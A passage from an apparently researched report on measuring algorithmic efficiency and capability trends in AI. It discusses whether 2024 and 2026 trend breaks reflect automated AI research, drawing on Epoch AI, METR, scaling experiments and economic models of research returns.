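A factor of 6.5 is also small next to the uncertainty in both totals. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the experimental total ranges from 485x to 35,860x, even when the curves are fixed to match the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The 22,000x would fall to about 300x over the same period with a halving time of 14 months, the slow end of the first interval that Ho and colleagues published. The yearly rates are also a little closer than they look, because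 Gundlach's team spreads its 3,360x over 11 years to get 2.1x a year, whereas 22,000x at 2.8x a year takes less than ten years.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, objects mainly to the extrapolation. Gundlach's team used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP for the LSTM runs and projected the results five or six orders of magnitude upward, and the curve might bend over that range. The team also concedes that there is little published work on tuning LSTMs as they grow, so better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that transformers scale better than LSTMs is more secure than the 352x figure, since Droppo and Elibol had found the same in speech models in 2021.

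### How faster compute growth can bend the series

Scale dependence makes trend breaks harder to identify because the measured growth rate depends on which older method the analyst uses as the reference. Suppose developers stop inventing things and just train the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, efficiency relative to an LSTM would still grow about 63% a year, because the LSTM would fall further behind as compute increased. Efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer would not grow at all, assuming mixture-of-experts provides a constant 2x saving.

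Measured efficiency growth also depends on how fast compute grows. The multiplier is a power of compute, so its growth rate on a log scale rises by the same factor as that of compute. The paper cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1x a year. If that rose to 6x a year, efficiency relative to an LSTM would show an acceleration factor of about 1.3, even without new ideas or help from AI. A factor of 2 would require compute to grow about 17x a year, which is hard to sustain. Faster compute growth can therefore explain a modest acceleration more easily than a large and lasting one.

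A real speedup in research can also go undetected. Suppose efficiency grows 2.8x a year, the product of 1.63x from larger runs and 1.7x from new methods. If compute stops growing while research doubles its pace, larger runs contribute nothing and new methods contribute 1.7² ≈ 2.9x, so the measured rate barely changes.

This ambiguity affects the newest evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

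This striking bend avoids the problem of changing benchmarks, but loss depends on training compute as well as efficiency. A developer that had kept its pretraining runs about the same size for years and then did a much larger one would see a similar drop. Because the test text is OpenAI's own code, more or better code in the training data could also lower the loss without any change to the algorithms.

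According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since written on X that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, often far less, and that these include models that advanced the frontier. This makes enormous training runs a less likely explanation for Anthropic's recent progress. It doesn't rule out fast compute growth, though, because a developer could go from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year and stay below 10²⁶.

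### Davidson's same-compute calculation

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses invented numbers to explore how much scale dependence distorts the measurements that companies make for themselves.

In his example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it calculates that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The efficiency gain is

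10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3x

Davidson guesses that rumours of gains of 10x a year come from calculations like this one. The figure includes whatever extra benefit the new methods drew from the larger run. To take that out, the company can apply its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at equal compute is

(2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5x

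A company that switched from the same-compute calculation one year to the ordinary one the next would see a spurious acceleration factor of 1.3.

Davidson still thinks the bias is small in practice, because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months. If compute triples in a year, it grows only about 1.3-fold in three months, so a new method has little extra compute to benefit from before the company compares it with its predecessor. If the new methods in his example arrive evenly over the year and the company measures them each quarter, the overstatement for the whole year falls from about 33% to about 7%.

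Others think the effect is large. In notes on scale-dependent algorithms for Forethought, James Tillman uses the earlier version of the MIT paper to compare two histories from 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, doubling about every seven months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the transformer. Tillman adds that the MIT team may have understated scale dependence. It counted mixture-of-experts as a constant 2x gain, whereas one later paper put the gain at 7x at 10²² FLOP and another put it at 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two papers disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

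Much of this disagreement comes from the time span each comparison covers. Tillman measures against a single old method over eight years, during which compute grew by several orders of magnitude, while Davidson compares each generation with the previous one. Both can be right, and if they are, a bend in a long public series deserves more suspicion than one in a company's quarterly measurements.

Some methods may be impossible to discover until experiments reach a certain size, because in small tests they do nothing or do harm. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Partly for this reason, Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that progress might be much slower if training compute could not grow. If so, faster compute growth would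 bring new methods within reach sooner, and even frequent, perfect same-compute measurements would show progress speeding up. The extra progress would be real, but automated research need not have caused it.

### Better data as a second hidden component

In early 2026, Epoch AI's Ho observed that scale dependence can't easily explain why capabilities kept improving while training compute grew slowly. He thinks better data is a more likely cause. He also doubts that better algorithms alone explain the improvement. At 10x a year, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are not all that different.

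Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the gains credited to algorithms come from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Distillation shows how much training compute the choice of data can save. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

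Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested the split in September 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one open model recipe and one public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of recipe and text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections range from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a far larger web scrape. They could not compare losses meaningfully across different training texts, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

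At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data saved 12.0x in compute (1.51x a year) and the newest model recipe saved 3.7x (1.24x a year). Using both saved about 15x over the six years (1.57x a year), well short of the 44x expected from multiplying the separate savings. The two kinds of improvement seem to overlap, like the parts of Gundlach's transformer.

These proportions may not hold for frontier models. Filtering out poor text helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to waste, but a large model can absorb mediocre text, and heavy filtering may leave it too little to train on. Patel and his co-author also point out that many model improvements made large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. This benefit barely shows up in a small experiment. So the 12.0x could overstate data's share at the frontier. But the experiment also leaves out human expert data and synthetic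 data, which could raise that share.

Byrnes offers a wider breakdown, though he stresses that he wrote it quickly and has never trained a language model. He sorts progress into five kinds:

- **Core learning algorithms**, such as network design and optimizers. Apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, he thinks these have saved less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- **Techniques for long texts**, which he considers important but can't quantify.
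- **Optimizations for particular hardware.** These cut cost and time rather than the number of operations, and they eventually hit a ceiling because a chip can't be more than fully used.
- **Data**, including expert-written text and distillation.
- **New abilities that a compute multiplier describes poorly**, such as reasoning and handling images.

The hardware category could also inflate companies' own figures. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers later bring utilization back to 60%. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of about 4x a year may count this as a 1.5x algorithmic gain, even though the company has only regained its old efficiency on the larger cluster.

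As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source language model. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall. He suggests this might be 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimizations and 8x from data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and did not measure them, so the example shows only that his account is possible. Ho also has a reservation about the data explanation, because some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find extremely fast progress.

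The word "algorithmic" fits only measurements that hold the training data fixed, as the MIT experiments did. Estimates from benchmark scores measure software progress, some of which is bought. A developer that doubles its budget for expert-written problems may get a steeper curve without discovering anything. But data work may be among the easier parts of research to automate. Patel's article cites an observation by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that many past improvements in training text are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying alternatives and testing the results. A trend break that comes from data could therefore still be the result of automated research.

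### A measurement without these biases

A cleaner measurement would hold compute and data fixed while the methods change. Every few months, a developer would train a model with its newest recipe, using a fixed amount of compute C₀ and a fixed collection of text, and record the loss L_new on text that neither recipe had seen. The efficiency gain over an older recipe is

A = C_old(L_new) / C₀

where C_old(L_new) is the compute the older recipe needs to reach the same loss on the same training text. Repeating this at several values of C₀ would show whether the gain grows with scale. Training both recipes on both old and new text, as Patel and his co-author did, would separate out the contribution of data, provided the developer scored those models on the same tasks. A trend break would then appear as a lasting rise in the growth rate of A at the same C₀.

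C₀ has to be large, because an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP will miss a method that helps only at 10²⁵. Most outsiders therefore can't afford the measurement. It should cost much less for a leading developer that can read C_old from existing scaling curves for its older recipes. Davidson asks companies to publish the data for his same-compute calculation, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) similarly argues that they should release what they know. The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic help, but turning them into efficiency estimates also requires the training compute and data behind each point.

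Post-training needs its own version of the test because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published the company's loss curve. Task scores would capture the gains from reinforcement learning, but Tillman explains that a clean experiment is difficult because this stage comes last, after many choices about data and pretraining that also affect the result. He adds that much of its value probably lies in helping models with tasks unlike those they were trained on, and he knows of no clear public proposal for measuring that.

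## Public capability indices and the speed-up of 2024

Test scores are much easier to find than training compute figures, so many analysts first look for a change in the trend of capability scores and then ask how much of that change could be due to better software.

Scores also rise for other reasons. If s is the number of points by which the best score rises in a year, it splits roughly into three parts:

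s = k · ln f + u + v

Here f is the yearly growth factor of training compute, and k is the gain in capability from a given increase in compute, as in the *Rosetta Stone* equation. u is the gain from compute that models use at run time, for example when they write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and v is the remainder, which is software progress.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

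A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because nearly all models fail it at first and nearly all pass it a few years later. The ECI joins many benchmarks into one long scale. The idea comes from item response theory, which compares people who have answered different exam questions by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people at the same time.

In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark like one exam question:

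score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope (α) of 0.2, models with abilities of 140, 150 and 160 should score about 12%, 50% and 88%. Models at 180 and 190 should both score above 99%, so distinguishing them requires a harder benchmark. If some models have been tested on both benchmarks, a computer can work out how much harder the second one is by searching for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute.

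The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score. The units are arbitrary because Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a slope of 14 points a year is useful only when compared with another slope.

Epoch AI refits all the scores together, so each new batch of results can shift old ones. In its December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model in November. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) presents the change as a way to get better-justified error estimates. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on how the method handles perfect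 scores.

It is harder to tell whether a point at the top of the scale represents the same gain in capability as a point lower down. In theory the two are equal, but only because the S-shaped formula defines them that way. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. If the formula stretches the upper part of the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration.

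### Testing for a break

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Epoch AI first looked for a change in trend by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit put the breakpoint at April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

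Detectors of this kind are prone to false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran theirs on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They also compared the two-segment fit only with a single straight line, so the test couldn't distinguish a sudden bend from a gradual curve.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a much stronger test. It uses four measures of capability, mostly from 2023 onward.

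| Measure | What it covers | Evidence of a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Strong |
| METR time horizon, on a log scale | How long a task models can complete, mostly in software | Strong |
| Combined mathematics index | Competition and research-level problems | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks, with five attempts and no outside tools | None |

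The analysts fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is capability, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two unconnected lines | A jump and a new pace when reasoning models arrived |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a bend if the data justify it | A change of pace at some date |
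| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

A flexible curve can always follow past data more closely, so the analysts judged the curves by their forecasts, using expanding-window validation. They fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to a certain date, predicted the scores of later models, and recorded the error. Then they added the next model and repeated the process. They measured errors at several distances, up to 12 months ahead, but had chosen the six-month forecast in advance as the main test.

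They also prepared the data in four ways, in case the choice of models affected the results. One version used only record-setting models and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, and one of these drew a straight line between successive records so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

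On the three measures that sped up, the reasoning split forecast best overall. Reasoning models started higher than the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for its shape. The shape matters because a new training method could produce a second straight line, while a strengthening feedback loop should produce a curve that keeps getting steeper.

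Epoch AI has since repeated the ECI part of the analysis with models up to August 2026. Record scores by reasoning models rose in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The scores show little sign of further steepening. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

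The two lines may also explain why the earlier analysis placed the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other in September 2024, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. The earlier analysis required its segments to meet, so it could fit this jump only by starting the steep segment too early. The reasoning line, if extended backward, crosses the older one in February 2024.

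WeirdML V2 is the exception, and a single straight line fits it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers' recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on writing code in a few attempts without tools. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a bend.

The three other measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, such as choosing a promising research question.

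### Subtracting compute

Growth in training compute alone is unlikely to explain the bend. Ho and colleagues' average estimate of k for Meta's Llama models corresponds to about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute. If compute grew 4.1x a year throughout, it contributed about 5.6 points a year. That leaves 2.7 points a year from other sources before the April 2024 breakpoint and 9.8 after it. This remainder grew 3.6-fold, compared with 1.85-fold for the index slope, so subtracting a constant compute contribution makes the bend proportionally larger.

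Growth in training compute would have had to rise from 4.1x to about 24x a year to account for the whole bend. The highest k among the Llama families gives 18x, and the lowest gives 50x. Faster compute growth is therefore a poor explanation if k stayed the same, which is doubtful for reinforcement learning. The Llama figures mostly reflect pretraining, not the early gains from reinforcement learning that Amodei described, which took little compute.

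Run-time compute is harder to subtract. Epoch AI's list of scores includes models at settings such as "64k thinking", which allows up to about 64,000 tokens of reasoning, whereas older models answered almost immediately. Run-time compute has also kept growing since the first reasoning models. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote almost four times as much text as the median model on another composite index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. The supply of run-time compute is growing too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6x in a year.

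Testing every model with the same token budget would remove part of this effect. The rest would still be hard to classify, because training a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning is itself a software advance. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that Anson Ho and Arden Berg found reasoning models to be as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. The 3.6-fold figure therefore combines a real improvement in methods with a higher cost of running the models.

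### METR's time horizon

METR tests models on tasks that it has timed skilled people doing. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing. Unlike the ECI, this scale has a natural unit.

METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3x a year. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points. In early 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and recalculated. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update, the horizon doubled about every four months among models from 2024 and 2025, and about every three months among those from 2025 alone. The post's middle figure of 3.5 months is growth of about 10x a year and gives an acceleration factor of 2. Epoch AI's two-segment fit to METR's older data gave a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting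 in October 2024.

The latest models are near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The longest horizon was roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, but METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 91 minutes. Taken at face value, that is still one doubling every three and a half months, although METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

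One reader of the post pointed out that the horizon for 80% success, a stricter standard than 50%, rose quickly while developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, then seemed to return to its earlier slope after o3. Others suspected that the recent 50% estimates were noisy.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the 2024 trend breaks in the ECI and METR's time horizon could share a measurement error, since people design benchmarks around the models of the day. The time horizon has a natural unit, which makes a pure scaling error less likely, but this doesn't help if both measures overrepresent the tasks that developers train for. In that case, progress did accelerate, but on a narrower range of work.

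### A break without automated research

The 2024 break is a useful control case. It was large, has lasted about two years, and has a good explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, training models to write out their reasoning, and spending more compute on each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes, but people could make all of them without AI doing the research.

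AI systems of the time were also poor researchers. In METR's data, the best models of early 2024 had time horizons of under ten minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, had a time horizon of about 19 minutes. Matheus Popst argued in an Alignment Forum comment that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding help sped up researchers. He dated useful help to autumn 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, but his evidence for this was anecdotal.

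AI may still have contributed to the speed-up, since programmers already used it to complete code in 2024 and developers used models to generate and grade training data. But its contribution as a research assistant was probably small. Benjamin Todd's May 2026 review, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, uses an estimate that the much better tools of that spring raised researchers' productivity 1.6x. He calculates that this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2x, because research also needs compute. The weaker tools of 2024 can hardly explain a near doubling.

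AI help is harder to rule out as a reason the faster pace continued. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. But the ECI record kept rising at the same rate until at least June 2026. Reinforcement learning may have kept producing gains for longer than expected. Growing help from AI may also have offset its diminishing returns, and the two effects together could look like a straight line.

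### Signs of a second speed-up in 2026

Todd wrote his review after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. The model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's AECI, but outside estimates of its ECI score were roughly on trend.

These two results aren't independent because, as a reader pointed out, the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores. The estimates mainly compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google as well as with earlier Claude models. A jump that disappears in this wider comparison fits Todd's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up. He also thought an unusually large training run was plausible, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. Either explanation would mean a rise in the level of the series without a lasting change in its slope.

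Todd doubted that AI help had caused the pace to triple. Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from Mythos at 4x, but the company estimated that even a gain that large would speed up overall progress less than twofold.

The commercial signs he examined are also ambiguous. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualized 8x in early 2026. Much of this acceleration could come from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about 10x a year and OpenAI 3x to 4x, so their combined growth would speed up even if neither company's did. The price of renting AI chips, which normally falls about 30% a year, had risen 30% in four months. Chips becoming able to do more valuable work would explain the rise, but so would a surge of customers for AI coding tools.

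Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases beat the ECI trend. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored only half a point above the line that Epoch AI later fitted, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored two points below it. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the record with 166, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026). That score was almost exactly on the line.

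Claude Fable 5.2 is the first clear candidate for a departure from the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on November 11 that its score of 174 was above the pre-Astra trend. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended to that week, gives 168, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for a new record-setting model. The score is therefore at the very top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend line.

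One model can't establish a new slope, and this model's score is hard to compare with the earlier trend. Epoch AI changed its statistical method a week before the announcement, so the score and the older trend line may not be on quite the same scale. The model also uses an exceptional amount of run-time compute, and an efficiency estimate would have to subtract the effect of that compute.

A high index score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do research. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but only 164 on the software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the institute expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

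## Adjusting for more researchers and more experiment compute

A trend break is evidence of automated AI research only if growth in human staff and experiment compute can't account for it. Both have been growing quickly at the leading AI companies, so an analyst first has to estimate how much progress would have sped up without automation.

### How research effort becomes efficiency

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technological progress in general. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to several kinds of software:

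(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and I is the research input, meaning all the effort that goes into finding better methods. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and the constant θ sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes how much the growth rate of efficiency rises when more research is done at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but λ is lower if teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

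With a positive β, efficiency growth slows if research effort stays constant, so steady growth requires research input to keep growing. A one-time increase in effort therefore doesn't cause a lasting trend break. If a company doubled its research input overnight and then expanded at its old pace, efficiency growth would double at first (with λ at 1) and then drift back to the old rate. Similarly, an AI assistant that doubled everyone's output once would speed up growth only temporarily. The uplift from AI tools would have to keep rising to cause a lasting break.

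In steady growth, efficiency rises by the same factor g_A every year, and research input rises by g_I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. The extra input has to cancel out the growing difficulty exactly:

λ · ln g_I = β · ln g_A

Rearranging this gives the returns to research:

r = λ / β = ln g_A / ln g_I

If r is 1.5, each doubling of research input comes with 1.5 doublings of efficiency, a gain of about 2.8x. Much of the interest in r comes from models in which AI progress can run away if r is above 1, but r can also be used to convert growth in inputs into expected growth in efficiency.

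Research input consists mainly of the labour of researchers, L, and experiment compute, E. A common way to combine them is

I = L^w · E^(1−w)

which means that

ln g_I = w · ln g_L + (1 − w) · ln g_E

Here w is the weight of labour, so 1% more labour raises research input by w%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al.) derives the weights from budgets. A company that wants the most research for its money will move spending between staff and chips until an extra dollar on either adds the same amount of research. Each input's weight then equals its share of research spending. If the company allocates its money badly, the shares still reflect what its managers believe the weights to be.

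### Published estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. For four of them, they had only one average rate of progress each, which they combined with broad prior assumptions. They used the number of people publishing papers on the subject as the input. For the fifth, the chess program Stockfish, they had 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran.

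| Field | Input counted | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |

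Counting authors leaves out compute. Researchers in computer vision had much more computing power in 2022 than in 2012, and some of the progress in the table probably came from the extra experiments this allowed. If compute grew faster than the number of authors, including it would raise the estimated growth of inputs and lower the estimate of r.

The simple ratio of growth rates can be badly misleading, as the Stockfish estimate shows. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, which would put r at about 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 that Erdil and colleagues got by fitting the full equation. The ratio is valid only in steady growth, which Stockfish had probably not reached. If r is 0.83, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%, so Stockfish seems to have spent years improving faster than its inputs could support in the long run. The same may be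 true of AI developers, and most estimates of r for AI use the simple ratio, so they may also be too high.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They start from the estimates above, giving most weight to computer vision, and add a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, because the median algorithm improved 28% a year on large problems while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7% a year. They argue that r for AI could be up to twice as high because post-training multiplies the gains from better training algorithms, and perhaps twice as high again because efficiency figures miss some new abilities.

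These upward adjustments are generous. If post-training counts as output, the people and chips that produced it have to count as input, and nobody has shown that the author counts include them in the right proportion. Eth and Davidson instead stress that all the progress in their data happened while computing power was growing, so r could be much lower if hardware stopped growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a lower estimate that does include compute. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all grow about 3x a year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The estimate depends heavily on staff growth. If staff grew only 1.5x a year, the same calculation would give an r well above 1, because the same progress would have come from less input.

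### Whether compute can replace researchers

The formula with fixed weights assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is exactly 1, since otherwise the weights would change. This elasticity measures how easily a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, and its value is disputed. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With complements, a shortage of one input increasingly holds back the other.

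Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how the ratio of compute to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed with the relative price of the two between 2014 and 2024. They used wages, chip rental prices, headcounts and training compute for 27 company-years, and got two opposite answers.

In the first version, the input is the amount of research compute. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending. This is what we would expect if compute can replace labour, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

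The second version counts near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. Because frontier models kept growing, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use staff instead. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

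Neither result is solid. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu had to fill in many of the wages from job postings and salary websites. They also lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. The second estimate doesn't depend on the fraction being exactly a third, but it could be badly wrong if the fraction changed much, because the assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant across companies and years.

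The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They also expect abundant labour to improve experiments, for instance by catching bugs before a run starts or stopping a run once the result is clear. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. But Eth and Davidson concede that researchers may learn little from tests at the scale of GPT-3 once the frontier is many generations ahead. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, efficiency gains don't help, because developers also use them to increase the effective size of the frontier run.

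Other models leave out one of the two inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experiment compute as the only input, partly because this simplifies the mathematics. In that model, halving compute growth also halves efficiency growth. Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, so his simulations can't show whether a shortage of it would hold back automated research.

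*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, describes the pair's evidence on substitution as inconclusive. It proposes that companies give teams random amounts of staff and experiment compute and compare the results. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

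### What is known about staff and compute

Total staff numbers are public for some companies, but research staff numbers mostly aren't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew 2x to 3x a year between 2022 and 2025. The Information reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 in 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026).

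That last expansion was part of a push to sell AI products to businesses. Epoch AI found from job postings that sales and related roles are now the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so total headcount has probably grown faster than the number of researchers. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. In its data on AI companies, Epoch AI warns that OpenAI's total includes many support staff, while Google employees in similar roles may not be counted as AI staff.

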